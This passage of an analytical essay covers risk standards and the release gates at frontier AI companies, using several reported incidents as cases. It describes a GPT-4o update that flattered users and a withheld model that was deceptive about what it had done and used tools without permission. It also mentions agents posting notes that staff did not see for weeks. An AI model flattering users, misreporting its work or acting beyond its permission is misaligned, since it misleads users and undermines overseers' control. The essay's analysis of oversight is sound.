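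The two measures would help more together than either would alone. With limits but no owner, managers would see a possible loss of €30,000 against a limit of €10,000 in a spreadsheet, but each might wait for another to act. If Fuchs were the owner but had no limits to apply, she would hear of the fault on Monday and have to decide under pressure whether the risk of a bad day justified a delay. She might well postpone anyway, but the product manager could ask her to prove that customers would find the trick, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was not ready to fly.

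Limits also fail if people can change them after seeing the results. ISO describes risk criteria as "dynamic" and recommends amending them if necessary, which makes sense when the law or the product changes. But NASA and Thiokol also changed their criteria, and so came to accept more and more damage to the O-rings. A company can allow necessary changes and guard against unjustified ones by requiring someone outside the project to approve any change, and by testing the system again under the new limits.

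### What the AI-specific documents add

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems probably wouldn't apply to a refund agent, so a shop that wants advice on who should approve its launch has to look mainly to voluntary documents.

The standard most closely related to ISO 31000 is ISO/IEC 23894, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It first appeared in 2023, and ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2024) is the identical European edition. Its clauses follow the numbering of ISO 31000, and many just refer back to it. ISO/IEC adds advice that top management identify individuals "with authority to address AI risks" and individuals, possibly the same ones, responsible for the processes that deal with those risks. It also recommends that organisations use escalations from a single AI project in higher-level risk management. In the shop's case, the managing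 director would learn about the refund trick and could ask whether it also works on the agent that changes delivery addresses. To answer her, the shop would need a list of all its AI systems, which ISO/IEC also recommends.

*ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, lists the level of automation among the standard's risk sources. In the shop's case, the trick would matter far less if the agent only drafted refunds for a clerk. But the standard's advice on authority and escalation sets no deadline, so the shop could follow it and still pass the warning upwards a week after the launch.

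ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements that a company must meet to be certified. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A certified company must assign responsibilities and authorities for managing AI, and designated managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept whatever risk remains. In the second version of the refund example, somebody would have had to sign off on a possible cost of €30,000 a day, or an auditor could have asked why nobody did.

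An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists controls, including a process for reporting concerns about an AI system at any point in its life. The accompanying guidance recommends confidential or anonymous reporting, qualified staff with the power to investigate and resolve a concern, timely escalation to management, and protection from reprisals. Another control is a deployment plan with requirements the system must meet before release. With these controls, the tester would have had a process for reporting her warning, and the launch would have depended on meeting the release requirements as well as on the date.

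A company may leave out a control if it justifies doing so, and it writes the deployment requirements itself. An auditor mainly checks whether the company has a working management system and follows it. If the shop set its limit at €1 million a day, it could in principle launch the faulty agent and keep its certificate.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and several items in it concern how warnings are routed. Companies that follow it document roles and lines of communication for AI risks so that every team knows them. They determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should proceed, which amounts to a release gate. They also assign specific people to override, disconnect or deactivate a system whose behaviour does not fit its intended use. At the shop,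 one of these people would have to pause the agent on the night after the launch, when Fuchs is asleep.

NIST comes closer to a stop rule than ISO does. If a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST advises that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner" until people can manage those risks. But it deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Without a figure such as the shop's €10,000, two managers could accept this advice and still disagree about whether to stop.

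Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, connect the steps of ISO 31000 with forms of human oversight. They rate a system by how strongly its output shapes a decision and by how bad a wrong decision would be, taking into account whether someone would detect the error in time. A matrix turns the two ratings into a risk level, and the treatment step then assigns a form of oversight:

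| Risk level | Form of oversight | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Human-in-command | Keep the final decision and use the AI only for support |
| Medium to medium-high | Human-in-the-loop | Approve each output before it takes effect |
| Low to medium | Human-on-the-loop | Watch the system and step in when something looks wrong |

The refund agent strongly shapes the decision because it makes the payment. If a single wrong refund counts as a minor consequence, the matrix gives a medium risk, which appears in two rows, so a clerk might have to approve all 2,000 refunds a day or none of them. At one minute each, approving them all would take 33 hours a day and use up much of what the agent was meant to save. If the tester's warning raised the consequence to medium, the risk would become medium-high and a clerk would have to approve each payment. The scheme is useful here because a warning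 can change how closely people supervise a system without anyone having to cancel the project.

In Kandikatla and Radeljić's scheme, every risk level leads to some form of oversight, and none leads to a decision not to release. The closest example is about bank loans, where the person in command controls when the bank uses the system and can pause it after finding systematic bias. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate the scheme with three scenarios, on loans, student performance and patient scheduling, but do not test whether it prevents harm.

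### Are the concepts too vague?

ISO 31000 has had academic critics since its first edition. In 2010 the British consultant Matthew Leitch called it unclear, impossible to comply with and likely to produce illogical decisions, and complained that it contained little about probability, data and models. Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, argued in 2011 that ISO's companion vocabulary failed to define many key concepts consistently. He objected mainly to the definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which the 2018 edition of ISO 31000 keeps.

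Under ISO's definition, a delay is a risk just as fraud is, because launching on Thursday is one of the shop's objectives. A product manager who resists a delay can therefore sincerely believe that he is managing risk. ISO/IEC 23894 includes a note that some other standards use "risk" only for possible harm, and that the difference often causes confusion.

The order of the steps can also mislead, because people compare a risk with the criteria before they consider what it would take to reduce it. A fault that could cost the shop €1,500 a day is within the shop's limit, but a programmer who can fix it in five minutes should still do so.

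Purdy (2010), in *ISO 31000:2009*, defends the standard, which he had helped to write. Different fields had long used conflicting definitions and methods, and the standard was meant to begin resolving these conflicts with one simple way of thinking about risk. Hundreds of risk professionals had contributed over four years and seven drafts. He concedes that the standard creates difficulties for people whose field has its own terms. Wide agreement helps when a fraud team, a lawyer and an engineer have to discuss the same launch. It probably also explains some of the standard's vagueness, because a definition that hundreds of people from different fields can accept has to be general. Aven and Ylönen (2019) objected that consensus among practitioners does not guarantee scientific quality, and that influential standards can hold a field back.

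While the first edition was being drafted, the IEC's advisory committee on safety withdrew its support, arguing that safety is a special case and that no risk to people is acceptable. The drafters replied that most human activities involve some risk to people and that a uniform process is useful. They were right that no one can reduce every risk to zero, but the committee also had a point, because a general process lets a manager weigh injuries against sales unless the company sets a separate limit for injuries.

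For a warning before a launch, the risk criteria matter more than the definitions. Once the shop has set a limit in euros, Fuchs can use it without knowing that ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives."

### No built-in stop rule

The lack of a stop rule is a more serious gap. ISO 31000 lists stopping as an option but does not say what result should trigger it, who must then act, or how soon. Paladin Risk, a consultancy, made a similar complaint about the 2017 draft of the current edition in a blog post, *RIP ISO 31000*, saying that the draft gave no guidance on how to achieve what it required.

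ISO has good reason to tell organisations to write their own limits, since no single number would suit a hospital, a bank and a software company. This is a weaker reason for leaving out a rule that a project must wait while a serious warning is unresolved, because a hospital and a software company could both follow that rule. ISO could ask every organisation to state in advance which results would halt a project and who would confirm the halt, and let each organisation choose those results.

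### Risk matrices

Many organisations evaluate risks with a matrix, a grid that combines ratings for likelihood and consequences. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one. He also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

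Suppose a risk matrix rates a likelihood below 33% as low and one from 33% to 67% as medium, and rates any loss between €10,000 and €100,000 as medium. One fault has a 30% chance of costing €90,000, an expected loss of €27,000. Another has a 35% chance of costing €11,000, an expected loss of €3,850. Both losses are rated medium, but the second fault is rated higher for likelihood. A team that handles the highest-rated risks first would deal with the second fault before the first, although the first has seven times the expected loss.

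Cox also found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when the most damaging events are the least likely. This pattern is common in safety, where small mishaps are frequent and disasters are rare.

ISO 31000 does not require a matrix. It allows numerical analysis, and it recommends combining several techniques for severe events whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The fraud team's figure of 500 customers a day was a guess, and a calculation based on a guess can look more exact than it is. But unlike the label "medium" in the shop's second attempt, the figure gave people something to check. The others could see the guess and challenge it, and Fuchs could check whether a lower figure would change her decision. At 170 customers a day, the loss would still have exceeded the limit.

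### Paperwork in place of judgement

A company can complete every step on paper without anyone thinking hard about the danger. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a *safety case*, a document meant to show that the aircraft was safe to fly. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft's long record meant it was safe. BAE Systems, which prepared much of the document, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

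The Nimrod safety case did not follow ISO 31000, but the same thing can happen to any list of risks. An open entry is a possible danger that somebody has noticed and nobody has dealt with. Similarly, in the second refund example, the launch meeting skipped the fault because it was marked "medium".

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft, rather than abolished. Short records also make it easier to tell an overruled warning from a lost one. For this purpose, one page with the warning, the limit, the decision and the decision-maker's name is more useful than a long document with many signatures.

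### Does adopting a standard reduce harm?

ISO tells prospective users that ISO 31000 can help them achieve their objectives and identify threats, but gives no data to support this. No published study seems to compare accidents, or harm to the public, in organisations that use ISO 31000 with those in similar organisations that do not. Such a study would be hard to do because, without certificates, there is no list of users, and because each organisation adapts the guidelines to its own needs, so two users may have little in common.

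Research on related practices is more encouraging, but indirect. Robert Hoyt and Andre Liebenberg found in 2011 that American insurers with a company-wide risk management programme had a market value about 20% higher than others, after allowing for other differences. But market value does not measure harm to people, and well-run insurers may be more likely to start such programmes. A 2024 study by Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel is more relevant because it measured injuries. It found that American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard, went on to have fewer injuries than comparable uncertified ones.

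Serious AI incidents are harder to count and compare than workplace injuries because they are rarer and companies do not always disclose them. Still, ISO/IEC 42001 could make a similar study possible in a few years, because its certificates show which companies use it and since when.

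## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

ISO leaves each organisation to choose which results would halt a project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their choices in documents called safety frameworks. Each company describes which abilities would make a model dangerous, how its staff test for them, and who decides what to do when a model has one.

### Three frameworks

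OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*, for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches *High* until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches *Critical*, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

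OpenAI staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both and recommends whether to release the model, as OpenAI explained when it updated the framework in April 2025. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the recommendation. Peters reports in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that a board committee can delay a launch. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a stronger commitment that the committee may halt a release even if the framework's thresholds would allow it.

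Anthropic used to promise to hold back a model, or pause training, if it could not provide safeguards to match the model's abilities. It dropped most of that promise in February 2026. According to Billy Perrigo's report in Time, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), the company would now delay its work if its leaders both believed they were ahead in the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

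The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July and relies on *Risk Reports*. In these, Anthropic assesses the total risk from its models and the *marginal risk*, meaning the risk they add to that already posed by other companies' models, and gives its reasons for continuing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that if marginal risk is part of the case for going ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. The Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, chooses a majority of the company's directors. Since April, it has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026).

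Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which reached its third version in September 2025, lists *critical capability levels*. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Its staff and some outside testers | Its staff and some outside testers | Its staff and some outside testers |
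| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the risk assessment | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a person he designates | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy, under the 2024 version | An internal governance body, such as a safety council |
| Who can overrule | The board and its safety committee | The board; in some cases the Trust must also approve | Not set out in the framework |
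| What the board sees | Its committee oversees decisions and can ask for reports | Risk Reports | Not set out in the framework |
| Is there a stop rule? | Yes, but the chief executive judges whether the safeguards are sufficient | No fixed one since February 2026 | Yes, but the governance body judges whether the safety case is adequate |

Terms like "sufficiently minimized" and "adequate" require far more interpretation than a fixed limit such as the refund shop's €10,000 a day. The people who interpret them are usually also responsible for the company's revenue. OpenAI's board committee is the clearest exception, but there seem to be no public cases of it halting a release.

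All three companies have also left themselves room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and stay more protective than that company. Google DeepMind warns that its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. Anthropic covers the subject in an appendix. This flexibility makes sense for a single company, because pausing alone achieves less if a rival releases the same ability a month later. But if each company may relax its rules because another has, one careless release can lead all three to do so.

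### The joint safety board

A rule requiring approval before a release does little if nobody checks that the approval was given. In 2022, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major models before release. Keach Hagey's biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a meeting that winter at which OpenAI's directors discussed three contentious additions to GPT-4. Altman told them that the joint board had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

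Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the joint board's approval. According to Hagey, nobody mentioned this to OpenAI's directors during a six-hour meeting, and they learned of it just afterwards, when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway. Microsoft first told Kevin Roose of The New York Times that the tests had not used GPT-4. It later confirmed that some had used an early version, and that the joint board had approved those tests only after they took place.

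A third dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In Hagey's account, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need the joint board's review. When she asked Jason Kwon, the head of that department, he could not explain how Altman had got that impression.

Hagey relies heavily on people who later fell out with Altman. A law firm that investigated Altman's brief dismissal in November 2023 concluded that product safety concerns had not caused it. But Microsoft has confirmed that at least one test went ahead without the required approval, and the directors learned of it only through a chance conversation. A company can prevent this fairly easily by making its release software block deployment until the approving body has signed, and by sending each signature to the directors automatically.

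### The flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had decided to release it.

OpenAI had run an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and users seemed to like the update. The New York Times later reported that users with the update were also more likely to come back the next day. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release had said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please people at the expense of being honest or helpful, so the testers had no figure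 to support their impression. The company gave the test results more weight than the testers' judgement and released the update.

Suppose that users compare the two versions 10,000 times and prefer the new one 53% of the time. That result is six standard errors away from an even split, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. It shows only that people prefer the new model, and people like flattery, but it can still make the unease of a few testers seem like weak evidence. OpenAI had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably made the model more flattering. Because the training and the A/B test both rewarded approval, the test was poorly suited to catching the flattery.

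The people who could stop the release had received the testers' warning and overruled it. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision. It promised to treat deception, unreliability, made-up claims and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy and let volunteers try models early.

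This was a better remedy than another reporting channel, because the testers already had one. They lacked standing because, like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, they could not quantify their concern. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped them either, because it does not cover flattery.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

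OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, in that it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

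This time the testers had measurements and a baseline to compare them with. A rule that no model may be less honest than the last one also makes it harder to accept slightly worse results each time, as NASA did with its O-rings. The rule's weakness is that the last model might not have been honest enough.

Jain explained the decision in public, but it is not clear who made it. Under the framework, the chief executive or his delegate would have made it, though deception and overstepping permission are not among the framework's main categories of danger. It matters for judging whether the company's release checks work whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended a stop and Altman agreed, or Jain's team could have stopped the release by itself.

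### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, which some headlines conflated. The company had postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models and temporarily limited its own staff's use of one model.

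Anthropic delayed training and paused releases for different reasons. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed training to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment work, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic paused releases because it had found that its *misuse classifiers*, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It had limited internal use of the other model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

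Amodei wrote that "we" had made these decisions. He did not name a person or committee when he announced the training delay, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board or the Trust took part. He wrote that the delay could continue past January if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress. It would be more useful to publish what test result would end the delay, because outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic is satisfied.

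A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that someone inside the company would expose it, but neither had evidence. Anthropic could settle the question by showing an outside evaluator its earlier training schedule.

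Whatever the motive for the announcement, Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had raised $81 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Investors evidently do not always punish caution, but this also gives a company a reason to announce pauses that require little sacrifice.

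### Before the release gate

By the time a company reviews a model for release, it has trained the model, tested its most dangerous abilities and often let employees use it for daily work. A model that the company does not plan to sell may never get this review. The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research model of this kind.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that certain kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through outside use. This is plausible, because a model inside the company may work on the code that trains its successor or monitors its behaviour, and a customer's copy cannot reach that code.

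OpenAI accepts that models can take dangerous unauthorised actions during development as well as after release. The company says it paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, including some for GPT-6 Astra, to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI had found that Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

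Companies have since added gates at earlier stages, and Amodei has proposed that the law require some:

| Gate | What has to wait | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blocking alignment evaluation | Internal use | Adopted for GPT-6 Astra and similar models |
| Anthropic's review before internal deployment | Internal use | Adopted |
| Google DeepMind's safety case | Large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities | In the framework since September 2025 |
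| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new frontier model for capabilities research | Trial |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | The same, at every frontier company | Proposed law |
| A risk assessment | Start of training or internal use | Proposed law |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they review risks when deciding whether to release a frontier model or use it extensively themselves. The law does not specify which results should stop them from doing either.

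OpenAI calls its evaluation "blocking", meaning internal use cannot begin until the model passes. That makes it stronger than a review that runs while employees are already using the model. But it cannot protect against what happens during training or during the evaluation itself, when only isolation and monitoring can help. The trouble in July 2026 started during an evaluation.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower than an ordinary gate for internal use. It applies after the company trains a model that "advances the frontier", and delays only research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better ones, which in turn help build even better ones. It also lengthens the decision window for warnings by giving staff two weeks to notice something wrong with the model before it influences its successor.

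A two-week wait could end just as the first warning appears. At OpenAI, the agents posted the first note on their message board about two weeks before staff first saw it. The wait will also achieve little unless people are testing the model during it and somebody has the authority to extend it. Amodei's proposed law would allow a government agency to do so.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates how long these delays would postpone AI progress, using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in place while AI came to automate AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The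 six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

These are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks it slightly understates the effect of the training delay. Even so, if Anthropic keeps the small trial, it could matter more than the six-week delay that attracted the headlines. The company plans a broader policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

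### Auditors and evaluators

So far, companies have run nearly all of these release checks themselves. The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, is meant to add outside checks. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

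The auditors will arrive before there is a common standard to audit against. They could use January to learn how each company works and check facts that need no standard, such as whether the right person signed each release. But a company that writes its auditor's instructions before the standards exist may be reluctant to widen those instructions later. The accord is also voluntary, so it's unclear what would happen to a company that missed the deadline or ignored its auditor.

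An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company cannot cancel these audits when they become inconvenient. But a company that releases a model every six weeks makes eight or nine release decisions a year, so an auditor may not find a fault in the first model until seven more have been released. Annual audits are better suited to finding habits, such as approvals that always come the night before a launch, than to stopping the release of a particular model.

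Anthropic has gone further by giving outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan reported in September (*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, 2026). The evaluators come from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and have what Anthropic calls "employee-like access" to its models. Evaluators who work inside the company can see a model before release and ask about a strange result the same day. Such access would have helped METR's investigators at OpenAI, who had six days and depended on OpenAI for data.

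Under the law that Amodei proposes, such evaluators would assess a company's safety practices and verify that they work as described. They could advise on what they found but could not block a model's release or internal use. The government could block either if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland agrees, although he expects disputes over these judgements because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

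Auditors' independence is also a problem when companies choose and pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing its debts, and Congress then banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Accenture has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 and trains its consultants to use Anthropic's models. There is no sign that the partnership has influenced Accenture's evaluators, but an audit law could require a stricter separation.

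### Can a company bind itself?

The communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race while it prepared to sell shares. The writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says it does not always do so, and considers even its best practice "woefully inadequate".

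Deadlines have put pressure on safety tests before. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed safety tests for the original GPT-4o into one week and had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation can save weeks, but mostly by speeding up tests that people have already thought of, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that month.

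Companies can also change their release rules. In May 2025, eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet its security standard for more dangerous models, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Five versions of its policy took effect in 134 days between February and July 2026, and the August Risk Report lists new thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Some of these revisions may have been improvements, and several concerned outside review, but employees need a rule to stay the same long enough that they can use it to judge whether a result should stop a model.

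Anthropic argues that its policy was always meant to develop. When it introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and wanted more transparency and accountability. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument has some merit, because a promise that a company will break under pressure protects nobody, and a frank report on why it is continuing at least gives outsiders something to dispute. Anthropic also delayed its training in November although no fixed rule required it to, whereas the old promise never faced a test this expensive. But the same flexibility would have let Anthropic continue training without outsiders being able to say that it had broken a rule.

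The law now limits this freedom a little. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must follow its published framework or risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The fine is small for companies of this size, and they can decide how much to put in the framework they are legally required to follow. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, and OpenAI (2026) says that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. California probably could not enforce those practices if they appear only in another document.

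The 30 days also start when the limit changes, so a company can loosen a limit, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. A waiting period for rule changes would close this gap. If a looser limit applied only to models whose training began after the company announced it, executives could still correct a bad rule, but they could not change one to rescue a launch already in trouble.
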